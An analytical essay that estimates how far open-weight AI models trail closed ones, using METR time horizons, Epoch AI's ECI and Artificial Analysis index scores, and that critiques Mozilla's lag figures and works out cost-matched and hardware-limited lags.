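Multiplying the gap of 0.80 doublings by the closed models' doubling time estimates how long ago closed models were at the current open-weight level. Estimating how long open-weight models will take to reach the current closed level requires their own doubling time of 3.9 months, which gives a lag of 3.1 months. Mozilla's summary, "Open gets there four months later", describes the future catch-up but uses the figure for the past lag.

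### Which open-weight models METR had tested

METR's update log, which runs to 8 May 2026, lists few open-weight models. METR added DeepSeek-R1 in March 2025, DeepSeek-V3 and several Qwen models in June, gpt-oss-120b in August and, most recently, Kimi K2 Thinking in November.

Mozilla cites METR's newer set of tasks, which makes the problem worse. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that METR expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 but re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. None of the models in its table of revised horizons is open-weight, and *louismegatron's shortform* notes that the new data include no Chinese models. Mozilla's open-weight trend therefore probably comes from the original tasks. Its closed doubling time of 5.5 months is also closer to METR's original figure for models since 2023 (165 days, or 5.4 months) than to the figure from the new tasks (131 days, or 4.3 months).

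Here are the open-weight records on the original tasks, with the threshold lag for each:

| Open-weight model | Release date | Time horizon | First closed model at that horizon | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 7 June 2024 | 2.2 minutes | GPT-4 | 451 days |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19 September 2024 | 5.2 minutes | GPT-4 | 555 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 18.5 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 189 days |
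| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 26.9 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 update | 90 days |
| R1, May 2025 update | 28 May 2025 | 31.2 minutes | o1 | 162 days |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | 42.0 minutes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 162 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 54.2 minutes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 255 days |

The lags for DeepSeek's models are consistent with METR's conclusion that the company's mid-2025 models were about as capable as frontier models from late 2024. But the last lag is more than eight months, almost twice Mozilla's figure.

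Mozilla also puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. A ratio of 1.74 would give open-weight models a horizon of about 7 hours at that point, but the longest METR had measured for an open-weight model was 54 minutes, almost three doublings short. Kimi K3 may well have reached 7 hours, but without a test of K3, that figure is an extrapolation.

Mozilla calls its calculation a "simplified reproduction". It also advocates for open models, and its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, called the report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware. The same article describes Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months as in line with Epoch AI's estimate of four. This agreement only weakly supports either estimate, because Epoch AI's depends on its tie rule and Mozilla's depends on open-weight models from 2025 or earlier.

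### How the choice of models changes the fit

A least-squares line through the logarithms of the seven open-weight horizons gives a doubling time of 3.8 months. A line through the closed records since GPT-4 gives 5.7 months. Both are close to Mozilla's figures. Starting the lines later gives very different results:

| Models in the fit | Closed doubling time | Open-weight doubling time | Lag on 6 November 2025 | Lines cross |
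|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed from March 2023, open-weight from June 2024 | 5.7 months | 3.8 months | 6.3 months | November 2026 |
| Both from June 2024 | 4.6 months | 3.8 months | 6.2 months | March 2028 |
| Both from December 2024 | 4.7 months | 7.6 months | 8.9 months | Never |

The open-weight line in the bottom row differs only in leaving out the two Qwen models from 2024, which had very short horizons and weren't reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3's horizon was more than eight times that of Qwen2-72B, released less than seven months earlier, and this jump makes the whole open-weight trend look fast. From DeepSeek-V3 onwards, open-weight models improved more slowly than closed ones.

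The bottom row is the better guide to reasoning models, although its open-weight line is fitted to only five points. Its lag of 8.9 months is close to the threshold lag of 255 days (about 8.4 months) for Kimi K2 Thinking. The period in the top row is poorly suited to estimating the present lag because it mixes different stages of progress and its two lines start 15 months apart.

A fitted trend has the advantage of being less sensitive to small measurement changes when two models are almost level. Kimi K2 Thinking had a horizon of 54.2 minutes, just below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56.1. If METR had measured 57.2 minutes for Kimi K2 Thinking, the first closed model at that level would have been o3, and the threshold lag would have dropped from 255 days to 204. The lag between the lines in the top row would have changed by only about six days, because the fit also depends on the other models.

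The period also affects the closed trend. METR's doubling times range from 196 days to 89, depending on the period and the set of tasks. Applying each to Mozilla's ratio of 1.74 gives these lags:

| Closed models in METR's trend | Doubling time | Lag at a ratio of 1.74 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, original tasks | 196 days | 5.1 months |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.3 months |
| Since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 3.4 months |
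| Since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 2.9 months |
| Since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 2.3 months |

These lags exaggerate the effect of changing the period, because a steeper closed line usually also ends higher, which increases the ratio. In the three fits above, shortening the closed doubling time from 5.7 months to 4.6 barely changed the lag. The ratio and the doubling time should therefore come from the same fit. Converting one study's score gap with another study's rate, as in the ECI example, is only a rough check.

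### Lines that cross

The lag between two trend lines with different slopes changes over time, so an estimate of it needs a date, just as a current lag does. In the top fit, the lines are 6.3 months apart on the day Kimi K2 Thinking came out. If both continue, they are 4.4 months apart by late February 2026 and 1.4 months apart by 1 September.

If open-weight models are improving faster, the lines must eventually meet:

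time until the lines cross = score gap ÷ (open-weight rate − closed rate)

On Mozilla's figures, the gap is 0.80 doublings. Open-weight models gain a doubling every 3.9 months and closed models every 5.5, so the trend lines cross after 10.7 months. Mozilla's data is dated 1 September 2026, which puts the crossing in July 2027. If the gap instead describes the models of November 2025, when METR last added an open-weight one, the lines should have crossed around the end of September 2026.

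Neither date is very reliable, because a crossing date depends on the difference between two uncertain slopes. A small error in either slope can move the date by years, as the fits to METR's data show. On the ECI, the lines aren't converging. In Epoch AI's scores of May 2026, the closed frontier rose by 12.3 points a year from o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro, while the best open-weight score rose by 9.4 points a year from R1 to Kimi K2.6.

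Dborin's forecast that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026 had the same weakness. According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), published the day after that date, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still about 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Intelligence Index. The November 2026 crossing in the top fit hasn't happened on that index either, although the result could in principle be different on METR's tasks.

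Convergence may also slow before the lines meet. If open developers progress partly by copying methods that closed laboratories have shown to work, they have less left to copy as they get closer. A straight line fitted during the catch-up would not reflect this slowdown.

Even a trend for closed models alone can become outdated within months. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that frontier models could handle was doubling every 8 months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lowered this estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the new trend. AISI describes its fitted curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

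### Errors in the time horizons

The horizons are uncertain, often by a factor of two in either direction, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). By Mozilla's estimate, closed models' horizons double every 5.5 months, so a twofold error in the ratio between closed and open horizons would change the lag by 5.5 months, which is more than the lag itself.

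The error in a fitted lag should usually be smaller. Each line averages over several models, and an unusually easy set of tasks would lengthen everyone's horizon. But some errors mostly affect the strongest models, which are closed, and so do not cancel out:

- **Choice of tasks.** Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes on the private ones. That difference is worth about four months at a doubling time of 5.5 months. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5–10%.
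- **Shape of the success curve.** Reasonable alternatives to METR's curve shorten recent models' horizons by up to 35%, or about three and a half months.
- **A mistake in the fit.** Until March 2026, METR's calculation made the success curves slightly too shallow. Correcting this shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or almost two months, and had less effect on earlier models.

All three would tend to overstate the closed models' lead. METR thinks the limited range of tasks matters more than any of these modelling choices. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the new set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. *How to game the METR plot* makes a similar objection to the original set, in which only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long. The best closed models' horizons were in that range for much of 2025,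 and the post warns against drawing conclusions about closed and open models from so few tasks.

METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so its tasks can no longer track the newest closed models well. The tasks could still improve the estimate of the lag. METR has already measured closed models at many levels below 16 hours, and an open-weight model with a horizon in that range could be compared with the existing trend. Testing Kimi K3 would replace most of the extrapolation in Mozilla's figure with a measurement.

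## Comparing models at similar cost

GLM-5.2 reached 50 points on version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at least 103 days after the first closed model did. If only models that cost 60 cents per task or less are eligible, it was 28 days behind. With a limit of 50 cents, it was ahead. These figures are cost-matched lags. For a score S and a budget of c per task,

cost-matched lag = D(S, c) − T(S, c)

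T(S, c) is the first date on which a closed model scored at least S at a cost of c or less, and D(S, c) is the same date for open-weight models. The lag is negative if an open-weight model did so first.

A cost limit only removes models from the comparison, so it can delay the date when closed or open-weight models first reach a given score, but never make it earlier. The lag shrinks if the limit delays the closed date more and grows if it delays the open-weight date more. The first closed model to reach a high score is usually an expensive flagship, but under a tight limit it is often a small model released months later.

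### Price per token and cost per task

Developers charge by the token, with separate prices for input, output and cached input (text that the server has recently processed and can reuse at a discount). The cost of a task is therefore

cost = input tokens × input price + cached tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price

Reasoning tokens count as output, and models differ widely in how many they use. Suppose an open-weight model costs $4 per million output tokens and uses 40,000 of them on a problem, while a closed model costs $12 per million and uses 10,000. Excluding input costs, the open-weight model's answer costs 16 cents and the closed model's answer costs 12 cents, even though the closed model's tokens are three times as expensive.

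AISI's cybersecurity tests show how far the two measures can diverge. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports the cost of simulated attacks in which every model used 100 million tokens, and also the cost per short task that both models in a pair solved reliably:

| Comparison | Same number of tokens | Same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 (1.8 times) | $15 and $6 (2.5 times) |
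| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | $85 and $1.19 (71 times) | $12.50 and $0.28 (45 times) |

Comparing tokens alone would understate GLM-5.2's cost advantage and overstate V4 Pro's. The two columns come from different kinds of task, so token use may not explain the whole difference.

Token prices can also obscure an increase in the cost of using a model. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 was 30 to 40% more expensive to use than its predecessor because it needed more tokens. GPT-5.5 needed fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 but cost 50 to 90% more to use because OpenAI had raised the price per token.

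Artificial Analysis publishes figures that avoid this problem. According to its *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, the firm divides the cost of each evaluation by the number of tasks, then averages the results using the same weights as the index. Some of its reports instead give the cost of running the whole index. Either figure can be used to estimate the lag at similar cost if the scores come from the same version of the index.

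### One score at four budgets

Here are the lags at 50 points on version 4.1:

| Budget per task | First closed model | First open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | GPT-5.4 (5 March 2026) or earlier | GLM-5.2 (16 June) | at least 103 days |
| $0.60 | Gemini 3.5 Flash (19 May) | GLM-5.2 (16 June) | 28 days |
| $0.50 | Gemini 3.6 Flash (late July) | GLM-5.2 (16 June) | about −5 weeks |
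| $0.05 | None by 31 July | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (31 July) | Open-weight models ahead |

*DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, a news article, gives costs of 59 cents per task for the older Gemini model and 50 cents for the newer one, both of which scored 50. Artificial Analysis (2026) put GLM-5.2 at 32 cents in mid-July. A chart that Willison described about two weeks later puts it closer to 40 cents, still within the 50-cent limit. On the same chart, V4 Flash 0731 is alone at about 2.8 cents, and every higher-scoring model costs 40 cents or more.

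The three-cent figure in The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run* is the average cost of one task, although the article describes it as the cost of the full set of tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that running the whole index on the original V4 Flash cost $113 in April.

The middle two rows are less certain than they look, because they depend on which closed models and settings have published costs. If GPT-5.4 could reach 50 points for under 60 cents at a lower reasoning effort, the 28-day figure should be at least 103 days. OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna scored 51 and was on sale by the time Gemini 3.6 Flash came out, or soon after. If Luna cost less than 50 cents per task, open-weight models may have been ahead for less than five weeks.

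Version 4.0 of the index gives a similar result. The February 2026 article *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 51 points and cost $2,304 to run on the whole index, while the open-weight GLM-5 scored 50 and cost $547. With no cost limit, GLM-5 was at least 62 days behind GPT-5.2. With a limit of $1,000, it was eight days ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which cost $892.

At a slightly higher score, this advantage disappears. Kimi K2.6 was the first open-weight model to reach 54 points on version 4.0, 60 days after Gemini 3.1 Pro had passed that level. K2.6 cost $948, so a $1,000 limit leaves the lag at 60 days. A $900 limit makes the lag longer because it excludes K2.6 but not Gemini 3.1 Pro.

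Closed models can also be the better option for buyers on a low budget at higher scores. Kimi K3 scored 57 in July at 94 cents per task. In early September, Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reported a score of 59 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a closed model, at 58 cents per task. A buyer with a limit of 60 cents per task could therefore exceed K3's July score with Gemini 3.8 Flash but could not afford K3.

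These examples suggest that open-weight models have the greatest advantage at moderate scores and very low prices. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) raises the possibility that Chinese developers are settling on a different balance between capability and low prices than the leading American developers. If so, measuring the lag only at the highest scores misses much of what the Chinese developers are competing for.

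The balance between open-weight and closed models at similar cost can change quickly. In April, Artificial Analysis counted 9 open-weight models among the 13 on the Pareto frontier for score and price, meaning the models that no other model beat on both. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models made up most of the frontier for score and cost per task. Open-weight models have probably become less competitive, but the switch from price to cost per task may explain part of the change.

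### Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.6

Gemini 3 Flash, a small closed model, seems to have reached K2.6's level on the ECI four months before K2.6 came out. Google released Flash on 17 December 2025, and Epoch AI gave it 150.9 points. K2.6 followed 124 days later and scored 151.6.

Gemini 3 Flash was also much cheaper. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) gives a cost of $1,552 for running the index on that model, 5.5 times as much as for Gemini 3 Flash, which works out at about $282. K2.6's $948 is 3.4 times that amount. Most of the difference comes from output tokens:

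| | Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $3.00 | $4.00 |
| Output tokens used on the index | 72 million | about 160 million |
| Cost of those tokens | $216 | about $640 |
| Cost of the whole index | about $282 | $948 |

The token count for K2.6 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026) and covers only reasoning tokens, so the model's total output was slightly higher. K2.6 used more than twice as many tokens as Gemini 3 Flash, and each output token cost a third more.

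No plausible budget gives a cost-matched lag of 124 days. The budget must be at least $948 to include K2.6, and it would then probably include Gemini 3 Pro, which passed K2.6's level on the ECI a month before Gemini 3 Flash came out. When Gemini 3 Flash launched, Gemini 3 Pro cost about twice as much to run, which would be roughly $560 here. With both K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro included, the lag is 153 days, the same as without a limit. A budget low enough to exclude Gemini 3 Pro also excludes K2.6. Under such a budget, the lag behind Gemini 3 Flash was still growing when K2.6 came out.

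The two models may not be equally capable, either. On version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, Gemini 3 Flash scored 46 and K2.6 scored 54. The ECI's 90% interval for Gemini 3 Flash runs from 144.0 to 157.9, so the model's true level could be well below K2.6's. The comparison shows that a much cheaper closed model came close to K2.6 on one index, but not that it matched K2.6.

Epoch AI's 2026 table can't be used to estimate the lag at similar cost, because it doesn't separate effort settings. Pairing GPT-5.2's score of 153.7 with the cost of its low setting would make that performance look cheaper than it is. An estimate would need a separate ECI score for each setting and the cost of running the same tests at that setting.

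### CAISI's comparison with GPT-5.4 mini

CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, and also compared the model's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model left after CAISI removed those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token.

V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks in CAISI's cost comparison and more on the other two, ranging from 53% less to 41% more. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved. Its overall capability estimates for the two models were also close, at 800 ± 28 for V4 Pro and 749 ± 46 for GPT-5.4 mini (95% margins).

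GPT-5.4 mini came out 38 days before V4 Pro. If V4 Pro was the first open-weight model at GPT-5.4 mini's level and approximate cost, the cost-matched lag at that level was 38 days. At V4 Pro's slightly higher level, none of the American models CAISI considered was available at a similar price, so V4 Pro may have been ahead.

The estimated lag depends heavily on which closed model is used for comparison. Gemini 3 Flash had lower token prices than GPT-5.4 mini and a higher ECI score (150.9 against 148.7), so it should have passed CAISI's filter unless CAISI hadn't tested it or it did much worse on CAISI's benchmarks. Counting from Gemini 3 Flash's release gives a lag of 128 days instead of 38. Filtering by price per token can also exclude a model that has expensive tokens but uses few of them.

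An overall score may not reflect the weaknesses of small closed models. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts. Someone who wants to replace an open-weight model used for such tasks should also check scores on them specifically.

### Reasoning effort and repeated attempts

A budget is a simple way to decide which effort settings to allow. The estimator enters each setting separately, with its own score and cost, and excludes those that exceed the budget. In Willison's description of the chart, K3 at low effort costs roughly 28 cents, about ten times as much as V4 Flash 0731, without scoring higher. At maximum effort, K3 scored 57 for 94 cents. A 50-cent limit would therefore exclude K3's maximum-effort score but keep its low-effort score.

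A user can also spend more by asking a model to try again. If each attempt costs a and succeeds with probability p, and the user can recognise a correct answer, then

expected cost per solved task = a ÷ p

A model with a lower price per attempt can cost more per solved task. A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time costs $1.25 per solved task, while one that costs 40 cents per attempt and succeeds 25% of the time costs $1.60.

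Repeated attempts can also raise the score that a model reaches within a budget. For the $12.50 that Opus 4.5 cost per task in AISI's tests, V4 Pro could make 44 attempts at 28 cents each. If it had a 5% chance of solving a harder task on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, its chance of solving it at least once would be

1 − 0.95⁴⁴ ≈ 90%

This calculation is optimistic because a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time, and harder tasks may use more tokens than the ones the 28-cent figure is based on. The method also requires a reliable way to check answers, such as a test the finished program must pass. For a legal opinion, someone would have to read all 44 answers, which could easily cost more than running the model.

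AISI's costs cover only tasks that both models solved reliably, so they leave out failures. Artificial Analysis's cost per task includes failed tasks, so a model that uses many tokens on tasks it fails looks more expensive by that measure. Anyone estimating the lag should use the same measure for both models and say which one they used.

Even with the right measure, a price difference between two models doesn't always change the estimated lag. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks after about four months, and it cost $6 per task while Opus 4.6 cost $15. A limit of $10 per task excludes Opus 4.6, but GPT-5.3-Codex came out on the same day and performed similarly. If GPT-5.3-Codex cost less than $10 per task, the lag is still about four months.

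### Hosting prices and the cost of hardware

An open-weight model can have several prices at once because anyone with enough hardware can host it. Artificial Analysis' page *Kimi K2.6* lists ten providers of that model. The cost can vary widely even when one developer serves the same weights. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that running its index on Kimi K2 Thinking cost $380 through the slow endpoint (a web address through which programs reach the model) and $1,172 through the faster one. The endpoints produced about 8 and 50 tokens a second, respectively. A comparison with a $500 budget could therefore include the model only through the slow endpoint.

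Because some hosts run a model less accurately than others, the score and the price should come from the same host.

A model's price can also change after release. DeepSeek cut V4 Pro's price by 75% in May 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported that the cost of running the index on it fell to $268, from $1,071 in April. Under a $500 limit, V4 Pro's score of 52 therefore counts from the day of the price cut, not from its release. The cut also makes CAISI's comparison out of date, because at a quarter of the original price, V4 Pro would have been 65 to 88% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on all seven benchmarks.

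Closed developers cut prices too. OpenAI reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% the day before DeepSeek released V4 Flash 0731. Prices can also rise, and Mozilla reports that DeepSeek raised its output prices on 16 August to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. An estimator should record the price on each date, because today's prices can put an old model within a budget it exceeded at the time, or over a budget it met.

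Organisations that run an open-weight model themselves pay for chips instead of tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost at $0.32 to $0.39 per million tokens on Nvidia's H200 chips, depending on how fast each user gets an answer. On AMD's MI325X, it is $0.67 to $1.19. Moonshot's price for K2.6 averages $0.70 per million tokens, assuming 70% of them are cached input.

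Running K2.6 on H200s therefore looks cheaper, but SemiAnalysis uses the hardware costs of a very large cloud company and a workload that keeps the chips busy. Idle chips cost almost as much as busy ones, so

actual cost per token ≈ cost at full load ÷ share of capacity used

At half load, the H200 figures rise to between $0.64 and $0.78, about the same as Moonshot's price. At 10% load, they exceed $3. The comparison is rough because the two sources assume different mixtures of input and output, and it leaves out the cost of the staff who keep the system running.

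The price of a closed model includes its developer's profit margin, while the cost of running an open-weight model on one's own hardware doesn't. Comparing the two figures is right for a buyer choosing between the models, but not for someone who wants to know which laboratory builds more efficient ones, because a closed model could be cheap to run and still have a high price.

### Mozilla's comparison of Kimi K3 and Fable 5

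Mozilla describes K3 as two points behind Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index at 30% of the price. K3's list price is $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which implies prices of $10 and $50 for Fable 5.

The 30% figure is a ratio of token prices, but the ratio of costs per task is close to it. The Next Web gives 86 cents per task for K3 and $3.15 for Fable 5, or 27%. The score gap is also about right. Artificial Analysis had K3 at 57 in July, three points below Fable 5's 60. Mozilla used a slightly revised version of the index from August.

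K3 looks like much less of a bargain compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, Sol cost $1.04 per task, only ten cents more than K3, and scored higher. At "xhigh", its second-highest effort setting, Sol still scored 59 on the revised index, presumably for less than at its maximum setting. The Next Web later reported a cost of $1.86 for Sol, more than twice K3's 86 cents. Artificial Analysis had revised its index that summer, which may explain the increase, but K3's price advantage varies too much between these figures, from 10% to 54%, to support a precise claim.

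Mozilla's comparison also doesn't measure a lag, because K3 hadn't reached Fable 5's score. Estimating a cost-matched lag requires finding the first closed model that reached K3's score at K3's cost. With July's prices and a limit of $1.10 per task, Sol qualifies. OpenAI released it 18 days before K3's weights came out, so the lag is at least 18 days. The lag is longer if an earlier closed model, such as GPT-5.5 at reduced effort, also reached 57 points within that limit.

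### A limit on hardware

Some users care more about whether a model runs on a computer they already own than about the cost of each task. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models from no more than a year earlier. It hadn't published an update by late 2026.

A hardware limit that applies only to the open-weight model gives a related measure but not a cost-matched lag, because the closed model can still use a whole data centre. Such a limit can therefore never shorten the lag, whereas a limit on cost per task can shorten or even reverse it.

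Mozilla's figures for September 2026 allow a rough check. The best model that fits on one server was ten points below the top of the Intelligence Index, and the best one for a single graphics processor was 23 points below. The top score was about 61 at the time, so these models scored about 51 and 38:

| Hardware for the open-weight model | Approximate score | Closed model at that level | Lag on 1 September 2026 |
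|---|---|---|---|
| One server | 51 | GPT-5.4 (5 March 2026) | about 6 months |
| One graphics processor | 38 | Gemini 3 Flash (17 December 2025) or earlier | at least 8.5 months |

The second lag is a minimum because an earlier closed model may have matched Gemini 3 Flash's 39 points on the revised version. This lag is consistent with Epoch AI's finding of a year or less but can't confirm it. Mozilla's single processor may also be a data-centre chip, which can hold a larger model than a gaming card. The lag is probably longer for models that run on an ordinary home computer.
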